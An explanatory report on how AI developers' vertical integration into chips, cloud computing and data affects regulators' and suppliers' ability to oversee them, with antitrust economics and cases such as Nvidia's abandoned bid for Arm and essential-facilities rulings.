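# Vertical integration of AI developers into chips, cloud and data and its effect on oversight

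## Background: AI developers, their suppliers and the points where outsiders can intervene

Vertical integration is one firm's control of successive stages of production. A carmaker that buys a tyre company integrates vertically, and so does an AI developer that designs its own chips or builds its own data centres. The companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, once bought most of their equipment and computing time from others. By the end of 2026, several of them owned or designed a good part of what goes into a model, or had reserved it for years ahead, and some of their suppliers had also become developers.

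Competition authorities have studied vertical integration mostly for its effect on prices and rival firms. It also matters for oversight, meaning whether outsiders such as regulators, auditors and suppliers can see what a company is doing, check its claims and stop it if necessary. Many proposals for governing AI rely on a supplier that keeps its own records on a developer and can refuse to serve it. A developer that supplies itself has no such outside supplier, though it may also be a larger and more visible target for regulators than several small firms would be.

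More competition among cloud companies can make oversight of AI developers harder. If a developer contracts to buy all its computing from one cloud company, the contract hurts competition by shutting out other providers, but it also gives one outside firm a complete record of the developer's computing, which is useful to a regulator. If the developer splits the same work among five cloud companies, the other providers gain business, but each company holds only part of the record.

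### What goes into a frontier model

The chain begins with chips. A company such as Nvidia designs an accelerator, a chip for AI calculations, and sends the design to a separate manufacturer. The manufacturer prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which draw very fine patterns with light, and other companies cut, package and test the chips. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games and do many calculations at once. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are more specialised for AI. Few companies can do any of this. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) background paper for competition officials, reports that one firm holds more than 80% of the world market at each of three steps: ASML in advanced lithography tools, TSMC in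 making advanced AI chips, and Nvidia in GPUs for AI.

The finished chips go into data centres, where fast networks connect thousands of them so they can work on a single model. The industry calls the resulting computing power "compute". Compute providers supply it to customers or to model developers inside the same company, and those with the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Customers pay for what they use instead of buying chips. The three biggest cloud providers had 74% of the world market in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief from June 2026.

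Data is a separate input with separate owners. In *Digital Empires Reinforced*, an economic sketch of the industry from early 2024, Głowicka and Málek list publishing houses, firms that collect and package data, and the big cloud companies among these owners. Any number of developers can train on the same archive at once, although its owner may charge for access or refuse it. By contrast, as Aguirre (2024) points out in *On Labs and Fabs*, a chip that is busy with one user's work is unavailable to everyone else, and compute is also easier to measure than data or algorithms. Many plans for outside control therefore start from chips and data centres.

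The developer uses chips and data to train the model, producing a very large set of numbers called weights. Running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference, also takes compute, often from the same provider. The last step is a product, such as a chatbot, coding tool or search engine. Users' questions and corrections can become training data for the next model.

Upstream means the supply of inputs (chips, cloud, data), and downstream means what developers make from them (models and products). Engineers draw this supply chain as a "stack" with chips at the bottom, so a developer that moves down the stack moves upstream.

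### Three ways to control a supplier

Ownership is the simplest form of vertical integration. A firm can buy its supplier or develop the capability itself, as Google did when it began designing its own AI chips, called TPUs.

An equity stake gives a firm a share in another's gains and sometimes a say in its decisions. Amazon sells cloud computing to the developer Anthropic and also owns part of it. Fortune (2026) reported estimates that the stake was in the mid-to-high teens of per cent, worth roughly $135 billion to $160 billion when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before offering shares to the public, describes a class of generally non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Such a partner has no vote on who sits on the board but gains when Anthropic does well, which may make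 it less willing to police the company.

A long exclusive contract can tie two firms together even if neither buys shares in the other. In May 2024, Aguirre listed Microsoft's Azure as the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Aguirre calls both exclusive deals over key inputs and minority stakes "quasi-integration". Long, large contracts that are not exclusive are harder to classify. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes cloud commitments that could badly squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slowed. But Anthropic trains and runs its model, Claude, on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, so it has no exclusive supplier.

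Real deals mix these forms. The OECD's 2025 study lists a dozen agreements made over about six weeks in September and October 2025. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys its chips, and OpenAI obtained an option on 10% of the shares of Nvidia's competitor AMD.

Firms have ordinary reasons to integrate vertically. Aguirre's tentative list includes the fear of running short of compute and the cost of negotiating research-heavy projects with other companies. The OECD adds energy savings from custom chips and the removal of double margins, which arise when each firm in a supply chain adds its own mark-up to the previous firm's. It also warns that a firm with a strong position at one stage may use it to shut out rivals at another. Aguirre also lists companies' wish to be secretive, which bears directly on oversight.

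### Where the developers stand

Aguirre's paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a useful starting point. It covers 25 companies outside China, all 300 possible pairings between them, and about 80 mergers and acquisitions. Nine of the companies were active at more than one of five stages (lithography, chip manufacture, chip design, cloud and models). Only Google's parent, Alphabet, was at the frontier in all three of chip design, cloud and models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI appeared only as model developers.

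Two years later, that last group had expanded into other parts of the supply chain. *AI 軍備競賽重心轉移* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language round-up of press reports from July, describes OpenAI developing a chip with Broadcom, Anthropic building data centres with the cloud firm Fluidstack, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, renting out its Colossus supercomputer. By the end of 2026, the seven main American developers were positioned roughly as follows.

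| Developer | Chips | Data centres and cloud | Training data | Models and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Designs with Broadcom; buys from Nvidia and AMD | Rents, from Oracle among others | Collects public data; buys licences from publishers | Owns GPT and ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Rents use of Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips | Rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX; building sites with Fluidstack | Collects public data; buys some | Owns Claude |
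| Google | Designs TPUs | Owns, and rents out to others | Owns much, through Search and other services | Owns Gemini, Search and Workspace |
| Microsoft | Designs some; buys others | Owns Azure, and rents extra capacity | Owns some | Owns the Phi and MAI models and office software |
| Amazon | Designs Trainium and Inferentia | Owns AWS, and rents out to others | Owns some | Owns models; holds a stake in Anthropic |
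| Meta | Designs some; buys others | Owns, for its own use | Owns much, through Facebook | Owns Muse Spark and Facebook |
| SpaceX | Buys | Owns Colossus, and rents out capacity | Owns some, through the coding tool Cursor | Owns xAI's models and Cursor |

The entries for Microsoft's and Meta's chips rely on Aguirre's older map, and the press round-up is a limited source for the rest, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single cell. The table has no column for manufacturing because none of the seven firms made its own chips in 2024. A firm that "designs" an accelerator sends the design to a manufacturer such as TSMC.

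Companies in similar positions can also have different aims. *Alphabet and Amazon Custom Silicon* (Sirois, 2026), an investor's comparison, describes Google as betting on owning every layer and Amazon as betting that it will profit whichever model prevails. If that is right, Amazon has more reason than Google to keep serving outside developers.

### The oversight leverage points

An oversight leverage point is a place in the supply chain where an outsider can observe, check or halt AI development. There are six main ones, and most depend on two separate firms doing business with each other.

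The chip trade produces sales and export records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips, few enough for a monitor to follow chips from the factory onwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes tracing, which reveals a violation, from export controls, production caps and licences, which give a government the legal power to act on it. When a company designs a chip and keeps it for its own data centres, the factory still has a record of the chip, but there is no sale to an outside customer.

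Cloud billing and usage records show who rented how many accelerators and for how long, which is enough to roughly estimate the size of a training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes Heim and colleagues' case for using compute providers as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. It adds that the same firms run finished models for customers, so identity checks and record-keeping could in principle cover inference as well as training.

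A provider can also withhold compute by suspending an account, cutting a customer's allocation of accelerators or refusing to host an unlicensed model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as deployable today, since cloud companies already take these steps in the normal course of business. But the paper notes that customers can move to a provider in a country with laxer rules, and that providers can't cut off compute on a developer's own premises.

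Suppliers can also write contracts that limit use, grant a right to inspect, or require accident reports, and then enforce those terms in court. But commercial contracts are usually private. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) reports that participants wanted more openness about the terms on which suppliers grant access. Participants were concerned with rival firms, but this openness would also help a safety regulator.

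Data suppliers can also give investigators information. A publisher that has licensed its archive to a developer, as Axel Springer did to OpenAI, can say what it handed over and when. When a developer trains on its own users' posts, investigators have no such supplier to ask.

The remaining leverage point is a legal duty on the developer itself to obtain a licence, submit to an audit, or report its training runs and accidents. This duty can apply however integrated the developer is, because it doesn't depend on a supplier. Its weakness is that the regulator starts from the developer's own account and has to find other evidence to check it against.

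These leverage points all work best while a model stays with its developer. Once the developer publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own hardware. *Beyond Training* cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open models have therefore made control through compute partly obsolete.

### Two hypotheses

Integration might make oversight stronger or weaker. Aguirre set out both possibilities in 2024 and called for evidence from other regulated industries to help decide between them.

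One argument that vertical integration strengthens oversight is that a regulator can question one set of managers and hold one owner to account, and that owner cannot blame a separate cloud company. An integrated firm is also hard to hide. The five largest American technology companies put $400 billion into capital investment in 2025, and the OECD's 2026 brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Much of the AI share goes into very large, immovable buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, though secret sites and training spread over several places would make monitoring harder between hostile states. Aguirre adds that a big integrated firm may find it easier to meet strict privacy and security rules, and that it could quickly adopt a new standard across its own chips, such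 as built-in monitors or a shutdown mechanism.

One much-discussed hardware rule would slow the links between chips outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte per second, to stop anyone from secretly assembling a cluster for frontier training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that chips with such limits do not exist yet. An integrated firm could design them, but they would restrict the firm itself. Having few firms to supervise also has a drawback. The OECD's brief raises the concern that dominant integrated companies may gain undue influence over the rules.

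The opposing hypothesis is that outsiders lose information when a purchase becomes an internal transfer. An integrated company controls what others learn about how many accelerators it has and how large its training runs are. Aguirre's example is that outsiders knew less about Google's TPUs than about Nvidia's GPUs. Taxation offers a parallel. When one company sells to another, both record the sale, and under a value-added tax the buyer wants a record so that it can deduct the tax it paid. The tax office can then compare the two records. A firm that makes its own inputs issues no invoice for them, and Aguirre regards it as fairly well established that integrated firms can avoid tax more easily. It is much less certain whether the same holds for disclosure rules.

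Vertical integration may also remove a supplier that could refuse to serve the developer. This loss is real but easy to overstate, because the power to refuse often moves upstream. A developer with its own data centres still needs somebody to make its chips. However, a chip manufacturer's refusal takes effect more slowly than a cloud company's. A cloud company can suspend a job that is already running, whereas a chip manufacturer can only withhold future deliveries and cannot control the machines already installed.

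The effect of integration on oversight also depends on what kind of supplier the developer had before. The hypothesis that integration weakens oversight assumes an arm's-length supplier, which is neither owned by its customer nor competing with it, and so has its own records and interests. Few suppliers in this industry have ever fit that description. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell compute and develop models. Oracle, which had no model business in Aguirre's map, comes closer. When a developer leaves a cloud company that was already its rival or part-owner, oversight weakens less than the hypothesis implies.

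### Four questions

Since both hypotheses can be partly right about the same deal, it helps to break oversight into smaller questions.

One question for oversight is which outsiders hold information about a developer's chips, computing, data or models, and whether they receive it routinely or only on request.

An outsider who sees a developer's figure can verify it only with a second record, or a right of inspection, that the developer does not control.

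Some outsiders can cut off an AI developer's chips, compute or data, and some can legally order it to halt. Even where these powers formally exist, they may be slow or too costly to use.

The same contract clause could allow a cloud company to suspend a developer for breaking a safety rule, falling behind on its bills, or competing too well with it, so it is unclear whose interest that power serves.

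When a developer trains a model in a rented data centre, the cloud company can see the accelerators running and can stop the run by suspending the account. A regulator can also check the developer's statements against the company's bills. But the cloud company earns money for every hour the run continues, and stands to gain more if it owns shares in the developer. Moving the run to a data centre the developer owns removes this conflict of interest, along with the bills and the outside company's power to stop the run. A regulator could use inspectors and a legal power to halt the run instead, but this would require a new law and funding for the inspectors.

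## Nvidia and Arm: how owning an input can shut out rivals

On 13 September 2020 Nvidia announced that it would buy Arm, a British chip designer, from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The price was about $40 billion, according to the UK government's *Proposed acquisition of Arm Limited by NVIDIA Corporation*. Arm designed central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's software, and licensed the designs to companies that built them into their own chips. It sold no chips itself at the time. Some licensees took a finished design, while others licensed only the instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor carries out, and designed their own processors to run it. Nvidia and many of its rivals held Arm licences.

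Buying Arm would have given Nvidia control of an input that those rivals relied on. Competition authorities had to predict whether Nvidia would use that control against them. Authorities would face the same problem with a cloud company that sells computing power to a rival AI developer. They also had to consider whether Arm's customers would keep sharing confidential information with a supplier owned by a competitor.

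### The bid and the complaint

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2021) reported first, in July 2021, and found a realistic prospect that the merger would substantially reduce competition in chips for data centres, connected devices, cars and games consoles. A realistic prospect is a low standard, because a first-phase inquiry only decides whether to recommend a fuller one. In October, the European Commission's *Mergers* (2021), a press release, announced an in-depth investigation on similar grounds.

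In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 4–0 to sue to block Nvidia's acquisition of Arm. It named three worldwide markets in which Nvidia competed using Arm's technology: driver-assistance systems for cars, Arm-based CPUs for cloud companies, and SmartNICs, which are networking cards that take work off a server's CPU. *FTC seeks to maintain the neutrality of the Switzerland*, a commentary by the law firm Constantine Cannon, quotes the complaint's description of Arm's technology as a "critical input". The FTC alleged that Nvidia could restrict rivals' access to this input and would profit from doing so. It also alleged that Nvidia would obtain confidential information that rivals had given Arm, and would have less reason to let Arm develop anything that hurt Nvidia's own products.

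Nvidia abandoned its acquisition of Arm in February 2022, six months before the trial date. The FTC (2022) called this the first abandonment of a litigated vertical merger in many years. The FTC then dismissed its complaint, so no judge ruled on the theory or the facts. Skadden's *FTC sues to block $40 billion Nvidia acquisition of Arm* (2021), a law firm's commentary, notes that the public complaint gave no market shares for Nvidia. The CMA's report is the better source of evidence, although the CMA removed many figures before publishing it.

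### The argument that integration is harmless

In the mid-twentieth century, economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago made a strong case against such fears. They argued that a monopolist gains nothing by taking over its customers' business, because it can already collect the whole monopoly profit through the price of the input it sells.

A small example shows why. Suppose customers will buy Q units of a product at a price of P = 100 − Q, so nobody buys at 100 and each price cut of 1 sells one more unit. Each unit of the product needs one unit of an input, which costs nothing to make, and manufacturers have no other costs. One firm has a monopoly of the input and sells it to many competing manufacturers. If it charges 50, competition pushes the price of the product down to 50 as well. Customers buy 50 units and the supplier earns 2,500. No firm could earn more than that from these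 customers, because P × Q is highest when Q is 50. The supplier would therefore still earn 2,500 if it bought every manufacturer.

Integration can also benefit customers. Suppose that the supplier sells to a single manufacturer, which is itself a monopoly. If the supplier charges w for each unit, the manufacturer maximises its profit by selling (100 − w)/2 units. The supplier therefore earns w × (100 − w)/2, which is highest when w is 50. The manufacturer adds its own mark-up and sells 25 units at 75. The supplier earns 1,250 and the manufacturer 625, for a joint profit of 1,875. A single firm that owned both businesses would charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500, so the price would be a third lower and profit a third higher. The price is higher with separate firms because each ignores the sales that the other loses when it adds its mark-up, a problem economists call double marginalisation.

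The two firms could also achieve this with a contract. The supplier could sell the input at cost, which is zero here, and charge the manufacturer a fixed fee. The manufacturer would then choose a price of 50, and the firms could divide the 2,500 profit between them. Regulators who hear the efficiency argument therefore have reason to ask why a contract would not achieve the same result as a merger.

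*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a benefit and a drawback of integration in AI. It considers a developer that builds an AI model and a deployer that adapts it for an application. A rival model arrives in a later period. The deployer gradually learns to adapt the first model cheaply, but some of that skill doesn't transfer to other models. While the firms are separate, the developer's licence fee discourages the deployer from investing in adaptation. A merger removes the fee, so the deployer adapts more and learns more. But the merger also commits the application to the owner's model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

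Integration raises the two firms' joint profit, consumers' benefit and total welfare when the learning is strong, but can lower all three when it is weak. The harm to the firms' profit depends on the commitment to stop offering rival models, which a real owner need not make. Xu and colleagues' example of a deployer is the coding tool Cursor, which combines models from several developers and now belongs to SpaceX.

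Nvidia's case that the merger would improve efficiency relied more on new investment than on lower mark-ups. Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021) describes Arm as too small to challenge Intel and AMD, whose x86 instruction set dominated servers and personal computers. Several licensees had tried to sell Arm-based server chips and given up, including Qualcomm, which left that market in 2018. Nvidia promised to spend billions of dollars on Arm's designs and license them to everyone. It reasoned that GPUs work alongside CPUs, so more and better CPUs would help it sell more GPUs.

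This argument is serious because a firm has reason to help companies whose products make its own more valuable, but it is much weaker for companies whose products compete with the firm's. Nvidia already sold SmartNICs and was developing a server CPU called Grace, and in both markets it would have competed with companies that used Arm's designs.

### How an owner can gain by harming rivals

The Chicago argument assumes a single supplier that can collect all the profit through one price, and manufacturers with no market power of their own. Later economists found that when these assumptions are relaxed, a firm can profit from harming its rivals.

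Salop and Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs, even if it never drives them out of business or sells below cost. If two manufacturers with no costs face the same demand as before and each decides how much to make, each sells about 33 units at a price of about 33 and earns 1,111. If one of them then has to pay an extra 10 for each unit of an input, it cuts its output to about 27 units, and the price rises to about 37. Its profit falls to 711, while its competitor's rises to 1,344, even though the competitor has not improved its product.

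Ordover, Saloner and Salop explained in 1990 how a merger could shut out rivals even when the merging supplier has no monopoly. Suppose two suppliers compete to serve two manufacturers, which keeps the input's price low. One supplier merges with a manufacturer and stops selling to the other. The remaining supplier no longer faces competition for that customer and raises its price. Critics replied that the merged firm would have an incentive to resume selling, since it could profit by slightly undercutting the remaining supplier. The theory therefore works best when the merged firm can commit to not supplying the other manufacturer, for example by redesigning the input so that it fits only its own products.

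Rey and Tirole's 2007 survey starts from a supplier's difficulty in keeping promises. For example, a monopoly supplier facing two manufacturers would like to sell 25 units of input to each, for a final price of 50 and a total profit of 2,500. But the contracts are secret. Once the first manufacturer has agreed to take 25 units, the supplier and the second manufacturer can earn more together by selling 37.5 units than by selling 25, because part of the damage from the lower price falls on the first manufacturer. The first manufacturer expects this and refuses to pay the full monopoly price. The theory predicts that each manufacturer will sell about 33 units at a price of about 33, for a total profit of only 2,222. If the supplier buys one manufacturer and refuses to serve the other, it no longer has a customer to cheat, so the price returns to 50 and total profit to 2,500.

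With the same customers and costs, integration can lower the price from 75 to 50 or raise it from 33 to 50. The result depends on how the separate firms dealt with each other beforehand, so regulators have to look at the facts of each merger.

### The test of ability, incentive and effect

The CMA asked whether the merged firm would be able to harm its rivals through its control of the input, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition as a whole would suffer. All three conditions have to hold, because a firm may be able to hurt a rival but lose money by doing so, or may hurt one rival while several others keep prices down.

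A merged company's ability to shut out rivals depends mainly on what alternatives they have. Nearly all SmartNICs used Arm's designs, including those made by Intel, which has its own CPU technology. Nvidia and Arm pointed out that Arm-based chips had less than 5% of the server CPU market in 2020. The CMA replied that this share was growing fast, and that cloud companies designing their own CPUs had no good substitute for Arm because Intel and AMD kept x86 largely to themselves.

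Nvidia and Arm also argued that long-term licences, some of them perpetual, protected existing customers. The CMA gave this argument little weight because a licence for current designs might not cover future ones, and Arm provided some technical support at its own discretion. Economists call an outright refusal to supply total foreclosure. Partial foreclosure means supplying rivals on worse terms, for instance by charging higher royalties or releasing new designs to them a few months late. Such a delay would be hard for a licensee to detect and even harder to prove in court.

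The incentive comes down to a sum. Suppose that the owner of an input cuts off a rival, which then loses sales worth R. Some of those customers move to the owner's own product, and the share that does so is the diversion ratio, d. The owner's revenue therefore rises by d × R. It keeps only its profit margin on these sales, m, so it gains d × R × m. Against this, it gives up the profit U that it used to earn by supplying the rival. If the refusal frees some capacity, the owner can sell that capacity to somebody else for a profit F, which reduces the loss. Cutting off the rival pays if:

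**d × R × m > U − F**

Suppose a rival loses 1,000 in revenue when the owner of an input cuts it off. If 30% of that revenue shifts to the owner (the diversion ratio) and the owner's margin is 40%, the owner gains 120 in profit. Cutting off the rival is profitable if the input is a licence that earned the owner a profit of 50. It is unprofitable if the input is cloud computing that earned a profit of 200 and the accelerators would then stand idle. But if another customer would rent them for a profit of 100, the owner's net loss on the cloud computing is only 100, so cutting off the rival is profitable.

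When computing power is scarce, a cloud company loses less revenue by refusing a rival, because other customers are waiting. In a glut, it needs every customer it can find, including rivals. The same calculation applies to SpaceX's lease of computing power to Anthropic, which competes with SpaceX's own xAI. Arm could have recovered almost none of the revenue lost by refusing a licensee, because a design is never used up and refusing one licensee frees nothing to sell to another.

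The FTC and the CMA both relied on a version of this comparison. According to Skadden, the FTC alleged that Nvidia would probably make more from extra chip sales than from continuing to license Arm's technology neutrally. One licensee told the CMA that Nvidia's revenue from its products was far larger than Arm's revenue from licences.

The companies disputed the diversion ratio in particular. They argued that Arm-based chips had such a small share of the server market that there were few sales to win, and that damaging Arm's licensees would undermine the challenge to x86. The CMA answered that many customers wanted an alternative to Intel and AMD, so a customer who lost one Arm-based supplier might well turn to Nvidia. It also noted that Nvidia could limit its losses by targeting only its closest rivals. Neither side published a diversion ratio, and outsiders cannot do the calculation from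 the public record.

The formula also omits some costs. Other customers may leave when they see how the owner treated the first one. Rivals can retaliate, and Nvidia needed Intel and AMD because its GPUs went into servers built around their CPUs. These costs belong on the right-hand side, but they are hard to estimate, and a firm that expects to dominate the market may care little about them.

### A model of worse service for rivals

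Cutting off a customer is conspicuous, but an AI developer that sells access to its model could instead give rival applications slower responses, tighter usage limits or fewer features. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models when this would be profitable. It considers a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests. The company also has its own application, which competes with its customers' applications, and it chooses the quality of service that each receives.

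The condition has eight variables. Besanson gives most of them a value for Google:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Google |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that depends on the service from the AI model | 0.80 |
| m | The provider's profit margin on its own application | 0.40 |
| S | Market share of the provider's application | Not given |
| s | Market share of each rival application | Not given |
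| p | Price of access to the API | 0.15 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market | 0.50 |
| η | How strongly entry responds to the quality of service | 0.50 |
| q | Quality of service to rivals, from 0 to 1 | Follows from the model |

In this notation, the provider serves itself better than its rivals if:

**α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q**

The left-hand side is what the provider's application gains when its own service improves and its rivals' gets worse. The right-hand side is the API revenue the provider loses as rivals leave or never enter. The trade-off is the same as in the foreclosure condition, except that the provider makes small changes in quality instead of refusing access completely. Discrimination becomes more attractive as the application's margin rises, and less attractive as API access becomes more expensive or rivals find it easier to leave. A larger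 α widens the gap in service, because customers notice the difference more.

Besanson then compares four providers as they stood in April 2026. Google has the strongest incentive to discriminate, with a predicted gap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by OpenAI with 0.20. Besanson gives no figure for Microsoft, which has great power to favour its own services but had recently opened its Copilot assistant to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's consumer chatbot has a gap of only about 0.02, because some 80% of the company's revenue comes from businesses and API customers, whom it has strong reason not to drive away. The risk is higher in coding, where Anthropic's Claude Code competes with tools that other firms build on Anthropic's API.

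The ranking is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the equation and is better read as an informed judgement about which companies reach the most users. With Google's values and the 20 equal rivals that Besanson assumes, the left-hand side cannot exceed 0.084 whatever the market shares, and the right-hand side cannot fall below 0.0375. In Besanson's baseline the gap is the difference between the two sides, so Google's can be no more than about 0.05. At equal market shares, the equation would also put OpenAI ahead of Google, because OpenAI's margin is higher. Besanson says the ranking depends mainly on margins and on how many products each provider controls, but the equation doesn't include the number of products. The paper also wrongly describes Microsoft as having no foundation model of its own, despite its Phi and MAI models.

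Besanson acknowledges other limits. The model has a single provider, but the real market had three large ones serving business customers. It treats all rivals as identical and uses one variable, η, for everything a badly treated rival might do, from closing down to switching providers. Software that sends requests to whichever model is best makes switching easier and discrimination less profitable. Besanson presents the results as a comparative mapping of risk, not as estimates.

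The paper is more useful on how hard such conduct is to detect. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that the previous version had got worse, and some suspected that the company was diverting computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a shortage of capacity or a change in how people used the model would have looked the same from outside. An auditor could test for discrimination by sending identical requests through the provider's own application and its API at the same time of day for several months. As of April 2026, nobody had published systematic measurements of this kind.

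Safety can also be a reason for treating customers differently. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, to about a dozen partners. Under Besanson's model, this may be a form of foreclosure, because the chosen partners gain an advantage that their competitors cannot match. But wide release of a dangerous model could harm everyone. Besanson suggests accepting such restrictions if the developer publishes its reasons, admits competitors with a similar need, and says when it will release the model more widely. Anthropic had met these conditions, and its partners included Google and Microsoft. Without published reasons, an outsider would struggle to tell a safety measure from a commercial one.

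### Whether to act before the harm appears

Experts disagree about whether this calls for action now. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for intervention yet. Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), also describe fierce competition between the leading developers. But they say economies of scale and scope may increase concentration, and their two main concerns are vertical integration and the risk that the market tips towards one firm.

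Some of Besanson's figures support waiting. Anthropic's share of the market for business access to language models rose from about 12% in 2023 to 32% in 2026, which would have been difficult if incumbents had closed the market. Owning the route to customers did not guarantee success. Microsoft had 450 million paid seats for its office software, but Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% to 11.5% in the six months to January 2026.

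The argument for acting early is that waiting may do harm. Besanson also models a provider that treats outside developers well while attracting them, then gives them worse service once leaving would be expensive. If that is right, good conduct in a young market is weak evidence of good conduct later. The upstream markets, where Nvidia dominates the supply of GPUs for AI, are also far more concentrated than the market for models. On this evidence, Barnett's caution looks more convincing for models than for chips, where Korinek and Vipra's concern is more pressing. Regulators could begin measuring service gaps now, long before deciding on neutrality rules like those Besanson proposes.

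### What customers tell a neutral supplier

The case against Nvidia concerned information as well as prices and market shares. Arm's licensees told the CMA that they shared their product plans, sales figures and intended uses of Arm's designs with Arm. Arm needed some of this to calculate royalties, and some to fix faults or plan designs that customers would want. The licensees said they felt able to share it because Arm didn't compete with them. When Nvidia announced the deal, it had itself described Arm's neutrality as "foundational to its success".

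Nvidia and Arm later told regulators that licensees shared little sensitive information, but many licensees contradicted them. Some had commercial reasons to oppose the merger, and all were predicting how they would behave, so their evidence is weaker than a record of customers actually withholding information. Their prediction is still credible, since few companies would show a new product to a rival before launching it. The CMA expected the same caution to make companies reluctant to license x86 from Intel, because Intel competed with many of the companies it hoped to supply.

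Nvidia's ownership would have changed Arm's incentives. Arm could already see its customers' plans, check some of their sales through royalty reports and withhold its next design. As an independent company that depended on licence fees, it had reason to use these powers to help as many customers as possible. Under Nvidia, it would have had an owner that gained when some of those customers failed.

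The same applies to a cloud company that serves AI developers. It automatically records how many accelerators each customer uses, even if the customer distrusts it. But it depends on the customer to explain what a training run is for or what the next model should be able to do. A developer has good reason to withhold this information from a cloud company with a competing model, and a regulator that relies on the cloud company would then learn less. The Arm case is only indirect evidence of this effect, because Arm's licensees feared a competitor and were not hiding anything from a regulator.

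Nvidia offered to protect its rivals' secrets with a firewall, under which a separate company would license Arm's designs and pass only anonymous or combined figures to Nvidia. The firewall was one of eight commitments, which also included equal terms and equally early access to new designs. In its summary of the case, the CMA (2021) concluded that it could not specify such commitments clearly enough, or monitor and enforce them in a complicated and changing market. Checking a firewall inside a company also requires an outsider with access to the company's internal communications and enough technical knowledge to recognise a leak.

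Blocking the merger did not keep Arm neutral for long. Nvidia and Arm had warned the CMA in their *Initial Submission* (2021) that an independent Arm would face "no specific legal restrictions on its licensing practices". Arm has since begun selling its own data-centre processor, developed with Meta, which Tom's Hardware's *Arm moves beyond IP with AGI CPU silicon* describes as the first in the company's 35-year history. eWeek's *Arm Enters the AI Chip Market With New AGI Processor* points out that Arm now competes to some extent with Nvidia, Google and Amazon, all of which it supplies.

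Qualcomm, an Arm licensee, has already taken Arm to court with complaints about royalties, tools for testing chips and leaked threats over its licence, according to Dunya News' *Qualcomm, Arm head to court again in high-stakes contract dispute* (2026). In October 2026 a jury found that Arm had breached a licensing agreement and interfered in Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta, and awarded Qualcomm $2, according to Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*. The judge could still suspend Qualcomm's royalty payments for five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. The outcome so far bears out the CMA's doubts about how well a contract protects a customer from its supplier, because Qualcomm proved a breach but won almost no money.

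## Railway terminals, telephone networks and Android Auto: when an owner must share

The authorities that opposed Nvidia's purchase of Arm acted before Nvidia controlled the asset its rivals needed. Courts are much less willing to intervene when a company already owns such an asset and refuses to share it. According to the US Department of Justice, the Supreme Court has since 1919 recognised a firm's general right to choose its customers. European law starts from a similar principle.

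In a few cases, courts have required owners to share essential facilities, which are assets that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. An AI developer that wanted access to another company's computing power or data would have to rely on these precedents. They also show how much supervision a duty to share requires, which matters for oversight even if the developer would lose.

### From railway terminals to telephone wires

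In the early twentieth century, 24 railway lines met at St Louis, and none ran through the city. About half stopped on the far side of the Mississippi. Bridges cost too much for each railway to build its own, and hills left few routes into the city. At first, railways could choose between three systems of connecting tracks, which crossed the river by two bridges and a ferry. Then the Terminal Railroad Association acquired all three. Fourteen railways owned the association, and each could veto a new member. They had also promised to use its tracks forever for all their traffic across the river, which left little business for any new competitor.

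In *Terminal Railroad* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this combination broke the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The government wanted the association broken up, but the Court instead ordered the owners to admit any railway as an equal partner and to serve railways that did not join on terms as close to equal as possible. Railways could take disputes to the trial court, and the federal railway regulator kept its power over rates. If the parties could not agree on a plan, the court would separate the three systems again.

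*Otter Tail* (1973) concerned a power company that sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its franchise in a town expired, the residents could vote to run their own system, but they usually needed Otter Tail's lines to bring in power. Otter Tail refused to sell wholesale power to two such towns, Elbow Lake and Hankinson, or to carry power to them from other suppliers. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, while Hankinson gave up and renewed Otter Tail's franchise.

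The U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that required Otter Tail to sell power to the towns and carry it for them. Three of the seven judges who took part would have left the matter to the Federal Power Commission, which regulated the industry. The majority replied that Congress had given the commission only limited authority to order connections.

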